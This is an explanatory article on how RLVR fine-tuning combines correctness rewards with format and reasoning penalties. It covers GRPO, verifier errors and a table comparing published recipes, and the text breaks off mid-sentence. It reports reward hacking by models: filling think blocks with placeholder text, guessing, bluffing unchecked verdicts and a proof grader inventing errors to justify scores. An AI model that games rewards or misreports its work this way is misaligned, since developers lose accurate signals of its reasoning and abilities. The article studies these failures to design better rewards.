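# Composite rewards with format and reasoning penalties in language model fine-tuning: how they are built and what they do to accuracy

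## Why a reward for correct answers is given extra terms

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way of fine-tuning a language model in which a program checks each answer and sets a numerical reward. In the simplest form, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Many developers add a bonus for following a required layout or a deduction for breaking it, and sometimes a deduction for giving no reasoning or too little. The combined score is called a composite reward. Following one question through training helps explain why developers add these bonuses and deductions.

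### Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, the model instead learns from its own output. It writes several responses, a scoring rule grades them, and an update makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

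The score can come from a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict which of two responses people prefer. For mathematics and programming, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) identifies a stronger signal, which is whether the final answer matches the reference or the code passes its tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models, introduced the name RLVR for training on that signal. Its rule gives 10 points for a correct response and zero for any other. This last stage of training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 42.0 to 43.7 on the competition problems of MATH. *Where the Verifier Fails* (September 2026) calls RLVR the dominant recipe for training mathematical reasoning after pretraining.

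The policy is the model being trained, and a rollout is one complete response sampled from it. The model chooses each token based on the question and everything it has written so far. It usually receives a reward only once, at the end of the rollout.

### Finding the answer and checking it

In one problem from MATH500, a standard test set of 500 questions, each of seven islands independently has treasure with probability 1/5, and the model must find the probability that exactly four of them do. The answer is 448/15625. A rollout that reaches it will also contain many intermediate numbers, such as 35 (the number of ways to choose the islands), 1/625 and 64/125, so the checking program, or verifier, must first identify which number the model is giving as its answer. This step is called answer extraction.

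The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical way to check answers. A program parses the answer that follows the reasoning as a mathematical expression and compares the resulting string with the reference. If the strings differ, it tests whether they are mathematically equivalent. *Tulu 3* uses simpler rules. On GSM8K, its extractor takes the last number in the response. On MATH, it tries three ways of locating the answer, because models often ignored the format shown in the prompt's examples. Switching from one fixed pattern to this flexible scheme sometimes raised reported scores by up to 10 points without any change to the model.

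Developers can make answers easier to extract by prescribing a template. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, gives a much-copied example. Its prompt tells the model to put its reasoning between think tags and then its answer between answer tags. The extraction program then needs to search only the answer block. A strict extractor searches nowhere else, so it treats a correct answer outside that block as no answer.

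### From rewards to an update

The reward has to change the model's parameters, and the basic rule for that is the policy gradient with a baseline:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the rollout, $R$ its reward, and $\pi_\theta$ the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to each token. The gradient on the right is the direction of parameter change that makes this rollout's tokens more likely. The bracket in front is the rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline $b(x)$ for that question. The advantage sets how far the parameters move and whether they move along the gradient or against it.

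Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the model's parameters are, so the gradient of that sum is zero, and multiplying it by a constant baseline still gives zero. The baseline also lets wrong answers affect training. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, a wrong rollout would contribute nothing to the update.

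Older algorithms trained a separate network to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of rollouts for the same question and scores each against the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If the model tries the island problem four times and gets it right once, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, and their standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. The correct rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The four advantages sum to zero.

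Every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, so a sound step in a failed attempt becomes less likely and an irrelevant remark in a successful one becomes more likely. Only averaging over many rollouts corrects these errors. When all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the probability of this as $p^G+(1-p)^G$ for a group of $G$ rollouts on a question that the model solves with probability $p$. With $p$ at 0.25 and four rollouts, it is about 32%. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, the paper puts the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight.

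### What a correctness reward leaves open

All of this relies on the checker's verdict being right, and the most common error of rule-based checkers in mathematics is rejecting a correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses the island problem as an example. The model answered 0.028672, which equals 448/15625 exactly, but the checker rejected it because it was not written as a fraction. On the 500 questions of MATH500, the same checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones.

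When the checker rejects a correct answer because it cannot read it, the GRPO update makes the model less likely to produce that valid solution. If two of four rollouts solve the problem and both are marked correct, each gets an advantage of +1. If the checker cannot read one of the two, that rollout's advantage drops to −0.58, the same as the two that failed.

Rule-based verifiers reject more correct answers outside competition mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three of them on WebInstruct-Verified, a more varied set of questions, and found that they accepted only 35%, 47% and 58% of the correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier errors, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. These were usually rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

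A format term can help with some of these cases by teaching the model to close its tags and box its result. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports a strict checker failing because of boxing and punctuation. A format term does little when the model gives a decimal and the reference is a fraction, or when the two differ only in whether infinity has a plus sign, as in an example from *TinyV* (2025), so these cases need a better checker.

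Guessing is a separate problem, because the checker is correct when it rewards a lucky guess. On a question with four options, a model that guesses blindly earns 1 a quarter of the time. Four blind guesses produce a mixed group, with both right and wrong answers, about 68% of the time. If exactly one guess is right, it receives the same +1.73 that a careful derivation would have earned in its place. Medical exam questions are usually multiple choice, which gives a model many chances to be rewarded for guessing.

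Whether guessing spreads during training depends on the expected reward of the alternative. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) analysed a related choice, in which models judged whether a program contained a bug. The verdict "correct" earned a fixed reward $b$ with no check, while "buggy" earned $r$ only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed, which it did with probability $p$. To a first approximation, training favours the checkable attempt when $pr$ exceeds $b$ and the unchecked verdict when $pr$ is below $b$. Across seven conditions, which also covered logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run that started with $pr$ above $b$ ended with the model abandoning honest attempts. Runs that started with $pr$ below $b$ mostly ended in bluffing, unless the model's attempts improved fast enough to raise $pr$ above $b$.

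Applied to the four-option question, this suggests that working the problem out becomes more common in training only while it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. On questions too hard for the model, guessing earns as much reward or more. Applying the result here is an inference, because the bluff was rewarded every time, while a guess is rewarded only some of the time. Bottman and Oblomkov also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which changes the threshold.

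Some developers address guessing by filtering the training questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing yes/no and multiple-choice questions, along with those that have very common answers such as 0, 1 or π, out of concern that such questions teach the model to guess inside its chain of thought. This approach doesn't work when the task itself consists of multiple-choice questions.

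Finally, a correctness reward has no term for reasoning, so a bare 448/15625 in the answer block receives the same reward as a full derivation. *Tulu 3* put worked examples into its prompts to encourage step-by-step solutions, but a correct answer would have received the same reward without the steps. The appendix of *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this is why models take shortcuts on science benchmarks, since guessing and then checking the guess always beats giving up when only the final answer counts. It has no controlled training experiment to support this conjecture, but it proposes penalising the process as well as the outcome, which is the idea behind a reasoning penalty.

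### Format failures, bad reasoning and reward hacking

Discussions of composite rewards tend to run these together, partly because the reward itself cannot tell them apart.

A format failure is an error in how a response is laid out. For example, a model may derive 448/15625 but write it after the closing answer tag. A strict extractor then finds no answer, so the reward is 0, even though the answer is correct and the model has not exploited the scoring rule.

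A response can also earn a reward of 0 because its reasoning is wrong. For example, the model counts 21 ways of choosing four islands out of seven, when there are 35, and reports a wrong fraction. The 0 is deserved in this case, but occasionally two mistakes cancel out and a bad derivation earns a reward of 1.

Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that satisfies the scoring rule but not its purpose. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition. It distinguishes the proxy reward, which training optimises, from the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. If every policy that chooses its actions with some randomness is allowed, two reward functions can meet this condition only when one of them is constant, although there are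 less trivial cases with a finite set of policies. So we should not expect an added penalty to make a reward unhackable in this sense, though it may close particular loopholes.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, apply the definition to this kind of training by counting accepted errors as hacks. An accepted error is a response that passes the verifier but fails the intended task. They cite models that had to infer a general rule from labelled examples but just listed each example's label. These responses passed because the verifier checked only the labels. Average reward is then the probability of a correct response plus the probability of an accepted error, so it can rise while the probability of a correct response falls. They also prove that accepted errors cannot be detected from even a complete training record, because its only information about correctness is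 the verifier's own verdicts, so detecting them requires an independent audit of responses.

The amount of reward hacking found in mathematics depends on whether the task is to output the right number or to derive it. Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong number, and *Checking the Checkers* puts their precision in mathematics at 0.99 or better. But if the task is to derive the number, every lucky guess also counts as an accepted error, because the answer is right but was not derived.

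The same ambiguity affects how experimental results should be interpreted. A model that has learned only to close its tags will score higher under a strict answer extractor, even if it is no better at mathematics, and the gain may disappear under a lenient extractor. A drop in format violations also doesn't show that the model guesses less.

### Why developers want the reasoning on display

One reason to require more than a bare answer is the parsing problem already described, since separate blocks let the program identify which of many numbers to check. Another is that writing out the reasoning may improve accuracy. *DeepSeek-R1* cites earlier work in which models did substantially better on complex tasks when they wrote out intermediate steps. During training, the score of the paper's DeepSeek-R1-Zero model on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%,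 while its responses grew steadily longer. Training changed both at once, so those figures alone do not show that the extra length caused the improvement.

Extra terms can also help people check a model's reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* adds a format reward to its accuracy reward at equal weight, and justifies the think tags by interpretability and later analysis. Someone reading the failed island solution, for example, can find the line where 35 became 21. The benefit depends on the displayed steps being the ones that led to the answer, which the tags cannot guarantee.

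Each added term rewards something other than a correct answer, which gives training a second objective. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that rewarding the model for keeping its reasoning in one language made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance. Format terms and reasoning penalties raise the same question of whether they curb reward hacking and how much they lower accuracy.

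## What the reward checks and how the parts are combined

Most published checks for format and reasoning look only at the surface of a response, such as whether certain tags appear, how long the reasoning runs and how often a phrase recurs. A response can therefore pass all of these checks without containing any reasoning. A rule then combines the results with the answer's score into a single reward. Depending on the rule, the same failed check can remove the whole reward or have no effect on it.

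### Tags and fixed phrases

The most common check is a regular expression, a pattern that a program matches against the text. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, lists a typical set of conditions. The response must start with an opening think tag and contain exactly one pair of think tags. After the reasoning, a mathematics response must give the final answer in a LaTeX box, and a programming response must include at least one marked code block.

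Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, trained models to reason in ten languages. Their reward checks for a thinking label and for an answer after four hash signs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade mathematical proofs and then to write them. Their format check searches each of the model's proof reviews for two fixed phrases, including "Here is my evaluation of the solution:".

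A pattern that checks only for the think tags tests the text around the reasoning. The prompt in *DeepSeek-R1* illustrates the layout with the words "reasoning process here" between the tags. A model that copied this example word for word and added a guess would pass this check. A program can also search the reasoning block for phrases that give the answer away too early, but this also tests only wording.

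Tag checks also reject good work over small departures from the required format. A careful proof review that began "Here's my evaluation" would fail the fixed-phrase test. Under Mistral's conditions, a solution fails if it contains a second pair of think tags, even in a comment about the tags. Mistral's grader runs only the first code block in the answer section, so a correct program fails if a short code example comes before it.

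Habits from earlier training can make a model break the required format. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models on logic puzzles with a strict tag format. One candidate model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, kept writing Python code blocks that broke the format. Removing the system prompt and penalising certain markdown styles did not fully suppress the habit, and the researchers built on a general-purpose model instead.

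Partial credit makes these failures less severe. In *Train Long, Think Short*, Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) reward a well-formed think block and a well-formed answer block separately, so a response with one missing tag does not lose the whole format reward. However, a response with no think block still receives the answer-block share.

### Length, step markers and repetition

A minimum length is the simplest way to reject an empty think block. Wu and colleagues require at least 100 characters of reasoning before they pay the format reward, to stop the model from writing a few words and then the answer. Copying out the question would usually be enough to pass. Meanwhile, a complete solution to the island problem can fall short:

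`C(7,4) = 35, so P = 35 × (1/5)^4 × (4/5)^3 = 2240/78125 = 448/15625`

That line has 67 characters. The training questions also included both Chinese and Latin scripts, and a 100-character threshold represents far more content in Chinese characters than in Latin letters.

*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model trained with a penalty for wrong answers that depends on response length. A wrong answer scores close to −1 if the response is very short, and the score rises smoothly to −0.75 at 1,851 tokens and −0.5 at 3,702. They say the aim is to make the model think longer when it is getting the answer wrong.

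A reward for length invites padding, so they add a repetition penalty based on 5-grams, which are runs of five consecutive words:

$$R_{\text{rep}}=-\max\left(\frac{\#\{\text{5-grams occurring more than 5 times}\}}{\#\{\text{5-grams}\}},\ \frac{\text{highest count among those 5-grams}}{\#\{\text{words}\}/5}\right)$$

The first fraction measures how much of the response consists of recurring phrases, and the second measures how much consists of the most frequent one. If one five-word phrase appears six times in 300 words, the second fraction is 6/60, or 0.1. Neither fraction detects a loop that changes a word or two each time. A legitimate solution can incur a small penalty if it contains a long case analysis, which naturally reuses phrasing.

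The final reward weights the accuracy score by 8/13 and the repetition penalty by 1/13, which leaves the penalty too weak to stop padding from raising the reward for a wrong answer. A very short wrong answer receives about −0.62. If the model pads it to 3,702 tokens by looping a single five-word phrase, the accuracy part improves to −0.31 and the repetition penalty subtracts only 0.08, for a total of about −0.38. Nothing in the report indicates that the model learned to do this. Abdin and colleagues did observe that wrong responses grew longer faster than correct ones, which they attribute to the reward design and regard as desirable. They also found that AIME scores followed response length closely during training but were only weakly correlated with the reward.

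A program can also count step markers, such as "Step 1", "First" or numbered lines, and add a reward for each one up to a limit. This gives full credit to a numbered list of irrelevant remarks and none to a sound derivation in continuous prose. Rewarding particular words is also unreliable. Xie and colleagues compared the answer rewards of responses with and without certain words. Responses containing "verify" or "re-evaluate" scored higher, but those containing "recheck" scored lower, perhaps because the model used that word when it was unsure. The unhyphenated "reevaluate" also went with lower scores, though it hardly ever appeared. Even when a word correlates with higher scores, a model rewarded for using it could do so without checking anything.

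Another reason for caution is that models learn a layout quickly. During supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning, Abdin and colleagues saw their model start using think tags very early, while its accuracy kept improving for the rest of the run. The tags were therefore a poor indicator of how well the model could reason.

### Model judges

A second language model can assess the content of the reasoning, which pattern matching cannot do. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* on a single AIME problem, which is to count the integer pairs between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$. The equation factorises into two lines through the origin, with 67 and 51 integer points in that range. Both counts include the origin, so the answer is 117.

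A judge model with 32 billion parameters checks this solution for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The values rise to discourage the model being trained from collecting the easy credit and stopping. A final answer of 117 earns 1.0 regardless of which milestones the solution reaches. An answer of 118, the result of forgetting to subtract the origin, earns 0.6.

A list like this favours the method its designers had in mind. Another valid method is to count the 66 and 50 points other than the origin, then add the origin. A model that forgets the last step answers 116, which is as small a mistake as answering 118. But the list makes no special allowance for 116, so the response would score only 0.35 if the judge credited the first four milestones.

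Judges can also be exploited. Shao and colleagues initially rewarded their proof grader for matching the scores that human experts had given. The grader could therefore get full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right low score and inventing errors to justify it. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported errors existed and supported the score. After they added its verdict to the reward, the average quality of the grader's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier also produced those quality figures, so they may partly reflect the grader learning what the meta-verifier accepts. *DeepSeek-R1* uses no learned reward model for reasoning tasks, because its developers had seen such models lead to reward hacking in large-scale training.

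Some recipes use a judge more sparingly, to correct the mistakes of a rule-based checker. *FEVO* (Pang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a training recipe for financial questions, calls a language model only when the rules have rejected a long answer. The judge can accept a correct answer that the rules could not match, but it never checks answers that the rules wrongly accepted.

### The exploits in Logic-RL

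Xie and colleagues repeatedly changed their checks as their model learned to get around them. The training puzzles had three to seven characters, each of whom either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model had to work out who is who. A blind guess at the full solution is right between one time in 8 and one time in 128, so guessing earns the reward less often than on a four-option question, but it still does sometimes.

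Under the early rules, the model sometimes skipped the think block and answered directly, or put its reasoning inside the answer block. It also guessed repeatedly and returned to thinking after it had started an answer. A stricter pattern can catch much of this by counting the tags and checking their order. In other responses, the model added irrelevant nonsense to its answer, or filled the think block by repeating the question or writing phrases such as "thinking process here". These responses can have all the tags in place, so a pattern that checks only the tags can miss them.

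The list of exploits also includes correct answers written in a form the program could not extract, which are format failures rather than reward hacking.

The revised rules require each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order. The conclusion must be readable and easy to extract, and the think block must contain genuine reasoning. Xie and colleagues also recommend ending the prompt with an opening think tag, so that the model begins its response inside the block. They call the resulting reward "nearly unhackable", but the theorem of Skalse and colleagues is a reason to apply that description only to the exploits already found. A regular expression can count tags but cannot recognise genuine reasoning, which the placeholder text lacked.

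### Weighted sums

In the formulas that follow, $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and $f$ is 1 if the response passes the format check and 0 otherwise. The simplest rule adds the two with fixed weights:

$$R=w_c\,c+w_f\,f$$

The equal-weight reward in *DeepSeek-R1* is a sum of this kind, though the paper does not give the values its two parts can take. If each part is 0 or 1, as in Wu and colleagues' recipe, the total is 0, 1 or 2.

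When accuracy and format are worth one point each, the reward a correct answer loses for a broken layout depends on how the answer is extracted. With a lenient extractor, a correct answer outside its tags earns the accuracy point but not the format point, so it scores 1, the same as a wrong answer in perfect layout. With a strict extractor, the response earns neither point, so it loses the whole reward instead of half.

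Hammoud and colleagues add a third term for length and write out all the weights:

$$R=\lambda_c R_{\text{correct}}+\lambda_\ell R_{\text{length}}+\lambda_f R_{\text{format}}$$

When reward terms are simply added, a wrong answer can score higher than a correct one if a term that is easier to satisfy has enough weight. In one setting, correctness has a weight of 0.3 and length has a weight of 0.6. The length reward peaks when the response exactly meets a token budget and falls to zero at twice the budget. If each component has a maximum of 1, a wrong answer of exactly the right length earns 0.6 from these two terms, while a correct answer at more than twice the budget earns 0.3.

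Xie and colleagues also add two scores, but both can be negative. The format scores +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is not. The answer scores 2 if it is right, −1.5 if it is wrong, and −2 if it is missing or unreadable. A correctly formatted response therefore totals 3 if its answer is right and −0.5 if it is wrong. They check the answer only if the format is correct, so a response with a broken format presumably counts as having no answer and totals −3.

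### Tiers, overrides and gates

A tiered rule assigns one fixed score to each outcome. Pang and colleagues use three tiers:

$$R=\begin{cases}-2 & f=0\\ -1.5 & f=1,\ c=0\\ 2 & f=1,\ c=1\end{cases}$$

If the think tags or the answer box are wrong, the program assigns a reward of −2 without checking the answer. A separate penalty of 0.5 applies when neither Chinese nor English makes up at least 80% of the response. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) shows that many published rewards have the same three levels, with one value for a correct answer, one for a wrong answer in the right format and one for a broken format. A correct answer in a broken format has no level of its own because a response counts as correct only if its format is valid.

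An override starts from a score for the answer and replaces it when the format fails. In the recipe of Abdin and colleagues, with $L$ for the length of the response, the accuracy score is:

$$R_{\text{acc}}=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{invalid or missing think block}\\ -0.5 & \text{no end-of-sequence token}\\ g(c,L) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad R=\tfrac{8}{13}R_{\text{acc}}+\tfrac{1}{13}R_{\text{rep}}$$

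For a correct answer, $g$ is 1.0 up to 25,600 tokens and then falls to 0.5 at the limit of 31,744. For a wrong answer, it is the graded score between −1 and −0.5. The weights add up to 9/13, not 1, but this makes no difference under GRPO because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged.

The override for a faulty think block can lower a correct answer's score from 1 to −1, but it barely lowers the score of a very short wrong answer, which is already close to −1. A response with no end-of-sequence token, such as one cut off at the length limit, gets −0.5. This equals the highest score a wrong answer can get and is higher than any short wrong answer's score. A missing answer box does not trigger an override because an external model checks the answer instead.

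Gating makes a valid format the condition for any further reward. In *Magistral*, a response that breaks any of the format conditions scores 0 and goes no further. One that satisfies them receives 0.1 and proceeds to grading, where a correct answer adds 0.9:

$$R=f\,(0.1+0.9\,c)$$

The recipe also subtracts up to 0.1 as a response nears the length limit and adds 0.1 if it keeps to the user's language. Each adjustment can be as large as the format credit, so a wrong answer that is perfectly formatted but runs to the length limit can score 0. Conditioning works the other way and gives an easy reward, such as the one for length, only if the answer is correct.

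### Products and floors

A product rule multiplies the format result by the rest of the reward, with no separate payment for format. Shao and colleagues use one for their proof grader. If an expert gave a proof the score $s$ and the grader predicts $s'$, the reward is:

$$R=f\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

Here $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's score for the review. The model that writes proofs must also assess its own work, and its reward combines the two tasks:

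$$R=f\,\Bigl(0.76\,s+0.24\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)R_{\text{meta}}\Bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the trained grader's score for the proof, and $s'$ is the model's own assessment of it. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0 if the model presents it as perfect and 0.24 if the model accurately describes its flaws. For a proof worth 0.5, an accurate self-assessment earns 0.62, while claiming that the proof is complete earns at most 0.50. Correct formatting is only a precondition for the reward, and the secondary reward is for accurate self-assessment, which the designers value in its own right.

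When the bracket is 0, multiplying by $f$ has no effect. A worthless proof with a false claim of success therefore scores 0 whatever its format, so the reward does not favor correct formatting in such responses.

A floor at zero has the same effect on a reward that subtracts penalties. Clay and colleagues deduct 0.5 if the response does not end with a boxed answer and 0.3 if the judge finds the model going in circles without reaching the correct answer. They then replace any negative total with 0:

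$$R=\max\bigl(0,\ r_{\text{base}}-0.5\,m_{\text{box}}-0.3\,m_{\text{loop}}\bigr)$$

Each $m$ is 1 if the fault is present and 0 if not. For a response whose only fault is the missing box, the deduction is the smaller of 0.5 and $r_{\text{base}}$. The missing box therefore lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.1 if all five milestones are present, and from 0.35 to 0 if four are present. If none are present, the score is already 0 and nothing is deducted.

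Suppose four rollouts all fail with no milestones, and one of them also lacks the box. With the floor, all four score 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Without it, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −0.5, and GRPO would give the three boxed failures an advantage of +0.58 and the other −1.73. The floor removes the format penalty from the responses furthest from a solution. This slows format learning on hard questions, but it also avoids reinforcing wrong answers merely for being boxed.

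### Four responses under each rule

The table shows the scores of four responses under each recipe, counting each *DeepSeek-R1* reward as 0 or 1 and assuming no length, language or repetition penalties. For the Phi-4-reasoning recipe, the wrong answers are at least 3,702 tokens long and the format fault is a bad think block. For the recipe of Clay and colleagues, the format fault is a missing box, the correct response contains all five milestones and the wrong ones contain none.

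The last column shows how much of the distance from the worst response to the best a model can cover by fixing the format alone:

$$\text{format share}=\frac{R(\text{wrong, good format})-R(\text{wrong, bad format})}{R(\text{correct, good format})-R(\text{wrong, bad format})}$$

| Rule and recipe | Correct, good format | Correct, bad format | Wrong, good format | Wrong, bad format | Format share |
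|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, *DeepSeek-R1*, lenient extractor | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Weighted sum, *DeepSeek-R1*, strict extractor | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Sum with penalties, Xie and colleagues | 3 | −3 | −0.5 | −3 | 0.42 |
| Tiers, Pang and colleagues | 2 | −2 | −1.5 | −2 | 0.13 |
| Override, Abdin and colleagues | 0.62 | −0.62 | −0.31 | −0.62 | 0.25 |
| Gating, *Magistral* | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
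| Product, Shao and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.24 | 0 | 0 to 0.24 |
| Penalty with floor, Clay and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same penalty without the floor | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.33 |

In six of the nine rows, a correct answer in a bad format scores the same as a wrong answer in a bad format, so a valid derivation loses all credit if a tag is misplaced. In the product row, a wrong answer scores above zero only when it is accompanied by an honest self-assessment.

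Adding a constant to every reward, or rescaling them all, leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, so comparing raw scores across recipes can be misleading. The format shares of the tiered and gated recipes are almost the same, even though one scores a bad format −2 and the other scores it 0.

In a group with one correct response, two wrong ones in good format and one wrong one in bad format, the tiers give rewards of 2, −1.5, −1.5 and −2, which GRPO converts into advantages of +1.72, −0.47, −0.47 and −0.78. Gating gives rewards of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which become +1.72, −0.49, −0.49 and −0.74. The equal-weight sum gives 2, 1, 1 and 0, which become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The sum therefore does not discourage the wrong answers in good format, and it discourages the one in bad format almost twice as strongly as the other two schemes do.

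These figures compare the reward rules under one algorithm, which not all the developers used. Pang and colleagues trained with a modified VAPO, which estimates the baseline with a separate value network. Mistral subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of a larger batch.

### Which recipes faced a comparison

Most of these rules come from reports of successful training runs that had no comparison run with a different rule. *Magistral* reports that AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 26.8% to 73.6% during reinforcement learning, and Pang and colleagues report that their average across seven benchmarks rose from 76.7 to 85.0 in the same stage. Xie and colleagues' model improved from 19% to 89% average accuracy on logic puzzles. Each gain comes from the questions, the algorithm and the whole reward together, so none is evidence that the format rule helped.

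Several developers compared other parts of their training methods. Xie and colleagues compared three training algorithms. Pang and colleagues compared stages of training, and rewrote multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones to reduce guessing, but didn't measure how much this helped. Mistral tested a different change to the reward, giving programs partial credit for the share of tests they passed. Over 250 steps with a 24-billion-parameter model, this made training faster and cut the amount of discarded training data to a third, but lowered the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, by 2%.

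Researchers have studied rewards for consistent language somewhat more, with mixed results. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the language reward was the proportion of words in the target language, and it slightly lowered performance. Mistral gives a bonus when a classifier finds the same language in the question, the reasoning and the answer, and *Magistral* reports that reasoning performance held up.

Other experiments test the rules more directly. Hammoud and colleagues varied the weights on correctness and length. Shao and colleagues measured their grader's reviews before and after adding the meta-verifier, but they don't compare the product with a sum, or the weights 0.76 and 0.24 with others. Clay and colleagues compared their full milestone reward with a plain reward for the correct answer. The model solved the problem in 3.9% of 128 attempts before training, 10.2% after training on the plain reward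 and 92.2% after training on the milestone reward. This is a large effect on one problem, but the milestones, penalties and floor all changed together, so the result is little evidence of what the deduction for a missing box did.

Wu and colleagues trained a version without the format reward and concluded that the reward was crucial. They removed the layout check and the 100-character minimum at the same time, so it is unclear whether the minimum length contributed anything.

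## Theory: what a format penalty does to the behaviour that pays best

Reinforcement learning favours the behaviour with the highest average reward among those the model can produce. A format or reasoning penalty may change which behaviour that is, or it may only change how fast the model learns it. For the three-level rewards common in published recipes, a few lines of algebra are enough to tell which case applies.

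### Two differences set the incentives

Let a correct, well-formatted response earn $a$, a wrong but well-formatted one $b$, and a badly formatted one $c$, with $a>b>c$. (Here $c$ is a reward level, not the correctness indicator of the earlier formulas.) Let $P(\text{correct})$ be the probability that a response is right and passes the format check, and $P(\text{format})$ the probability that it passes, right or wrong. The expected reward is then:

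$$\begin{aligned}E[R]&=a\,P(\text{correct})+b\,\bigl(P(\text{format})-P(\text{correct})\bigr)+c\,\bigl(1-P(\text{format})\bigr)\\&=(a-b)\,P(\text{correct})+(b-c)\,P(\text{format})+c\end{aligned}$$

The final $c$ is the same whatever the model does, so only the two differences matter. The weight on correctness is $a-b$, and the weight on format is $b-c$. Levels of 1, 0 and −1 make both differences 1, so a percentage point of format compliance adds as much reward as a percentage point of accuracy. Pang and colleagues use levels of 2, −1.5 and −2 for financial questions, which give differences of 3.5 and 0.5, a ratio of seven to one. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) uses 1.1, 0.1 and 0, a ratio of ten to one.

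The ratio of the accuracy reward (the gap between right and wrong answers) to the format penalty (the gap between wrong answers and format failures) matters when the more accurate behaviour fails the format check more often. For example, a model might approach a hard question in two ways. A one-line answer is right 1% of the time and always passes the format check. A long derivation is right 10% of the time but passes only 85% of the time, because some responses run out of tokens before closing their tags. With rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a format failure, the one-line answer averages 0.01 and the derivation −0.05, so training favours the one-line answer. With rewards of 2, −1.5 and −2, the averages are −1.465 and −1.225, so training favours the derivation. The derivation is right 9 percentage points more often but fails the format check 15 points more often,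 so it has the higher average when the ratio is above 0.15/0.09, or about 1.7. If it passed the check as often as the one-line answer, it would have the higher average at any ratio.

The formula assumes that a correct answer in a bad format earns only $c$. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) instead subtracts a fixed amount between 0 and 1 for a bad format, so a correct answer still earns a positive reward. It does this because its models sometimes wrote several closing think tags, each followed by the same correct answer. With this penalty, fixing the format raises the reward by the same amount on every response. In the three-level scheme, fixing it raises the reward by $b-c$ for a wrong answer and $a-c$ for a right one.

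*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical failures in this kind of training, recommends the opposite change. It proposes multiplying format into the correctness reward instead of adding it, because its model had learned to collect format points while failing the problem. This sets $b$ equal to $c$ and removes the separate format term. Format still counts, because a badly formatted answer cannot earn $a$. As with Shao and colleagues' product rule, the model learns nothing about format from a question on which every answer earns the minimum.

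### Why hard questions draw the model towards format

Appendix A.5 of *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* works out how a three-level reward changes the reasoning that a model writes. Let $\pi$ be the model's current distribution over reasoning traces for a question. Let $q_{\text{correct}}$ be the distribution of those traces that end in a correct answer, and $q_{\text{format}}$ the distribution of those that end in a well-formatted one. The direction of the update is:

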